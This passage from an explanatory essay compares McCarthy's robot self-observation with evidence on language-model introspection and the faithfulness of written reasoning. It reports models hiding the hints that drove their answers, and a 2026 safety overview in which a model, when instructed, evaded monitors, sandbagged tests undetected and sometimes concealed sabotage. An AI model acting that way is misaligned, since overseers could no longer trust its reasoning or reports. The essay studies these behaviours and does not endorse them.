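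The model uses the same patterns in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The pattern for "spider" was active in the middle layers, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In Sonnet 4.5, such replacements worked for 70 percent of 50 two-step questions.

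The workspace resembles the part of memory that McCarthy called a robot's consciousness, where the robot would observe the same sentences it reasoned with. Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that language models partly work this way, because one exchange can change both what a model reports and what it infers.

They also show that a model's reports can differ from its behaviour. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its workspace. The model then identified the language as French, and when they asked it for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It was like the scheduler that reported one belief about Jones's quota while acting on another table. The researchers caused this fault, but it shows that writing Spanish doesn't depend on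 the information the model uses to report which language it is writing.

The workspace also casts doubt on the idea that models simply make up their wrong guesses. When the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by claiming to have detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant", which was already active while it read the question. Nothing had been injected, so the guess was wrong as a report of an injection, but it may have been right about what was active. Lederman and Mahowald used a simpler method to look for something similar in Qwen, and did not find "apple" unusually active before they injected anything.

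The workspace differs from McCarthy's design mainly in that, as far as this method can show, it contains words rather than sentences. "Spider" can be part of a belief about spiders, a question about them or a plan to mention one. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" and "thinking" were both active. This might mean that the model represented itself as thinking about an orange, or only that it represented the instruction. The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience.

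### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text resembles the contents of a McCarthy robot's memory. It consists of sentences, some of them about what the model knows or plans to do, and the model can read them as it continues. But the robot's sentences drive its actions by design. If the advice taker had lacked one of the premises it needed to derive its first command, it would have stayed at the desk. Researchers have to test whether a model's written reasoning drives its answers in the same way.

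The written reasoning has some effect on the answer, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers depended partly on which piece of its own reasoning it was continuing. But the network also has direct access to the original question, so something in the question can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but gave other reasons for their choices. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answer in the prompt. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models used the hints but acknowledged this in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. The text may still have helped these models reach their answers, but it was a poor record of why they gave them (a pedigree, in McCarthy's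 terms) because it left out the decisive premise.

Models can also misdescribe calculations they do without writing anything down. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. Inside the network, one process had estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. As with the elephant poem, the explanation seems to have come from people's descriptions of addition.

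A newer worry is that models may learn to control what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

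OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The tests therefore show what Astra can do when instructed, not that it usually hides its reasons. They still make its written reasoning weaker evidence of its motives. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what agents had written about their reasons, a method that would be less reliable with a model that could choose what to leave out.

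McCarthy wanted robots to control their own reasoning, but he didn't discuss whether a robot might use this control to affect what people could read in its memory. The robot's designer could inspect everything it stored, whereas someone reading a language model's reasoning sees only what the model has written.

### McCarthy's list and the evidence

The table sets the self-observations that McCarthy wanted in a robot beside the nearest evidence for each in language models.

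| What the robot should observe | Nearest evidence in language models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Its body and internal quantities, such as battery power | Estimating temperature (Comșa and Shanahan); finding the disturbed sentence (Hahami and colleagues) | The first relies on the model's own text, and the second works only for early layers of a small model |
| Whether it knows something | Features for unfamiliar names; estimates of the chance of being right | A familiar name can pass for knowledge of a particular fact |
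| Its past beliefs and actions | It can reread the conversation; earlier activations affect whether it accepts a word as its own (Lindsey) | A lasting record of beliefs that it never wrote down |
| Its goals | Describing a trained taste for risk (Betley and colleagues) | Which goals serve which others |
| Its intentions | Judging whether it meant a word (Lindsey) | Protection against planted intentions |
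| Why it believes something | Written reasoning | Hints and other influences that the text leaves out |
| Why it doesn't believe something | None in these experiments | A test of whether the explanation is true |
| Its whole mental state, as an object it can reason about | Detecting that something has changed (Lederman and Mahowald) | Knowing what changed, and which beliefs to doubt as a result |
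| What it can do and which actions it can choose | Predicting its own answers (Binder and colleagues) | Knowledge of the options it won't take |
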